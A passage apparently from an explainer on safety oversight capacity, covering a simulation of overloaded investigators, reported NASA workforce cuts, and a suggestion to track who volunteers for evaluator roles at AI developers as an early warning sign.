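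In the simulation, staff overwhelmed by too many investigations cut corners and fixed problems less well, which led to more problems. The same may happen at NASA. SpaceQ reports that budget cuts will reduce the agency's workforce to its smallest since 1960, and that the agency's safety panel fears the loss of technical oversight.

Dulac and colleagues suggest watching who applies for safety jobs, because employees know which assignments carry prestige. If a developer's best researchers stop volunteering to be evaluators, or those who volunteer leave within months, its leaders have a warning well before a missed flaw reaches the public.
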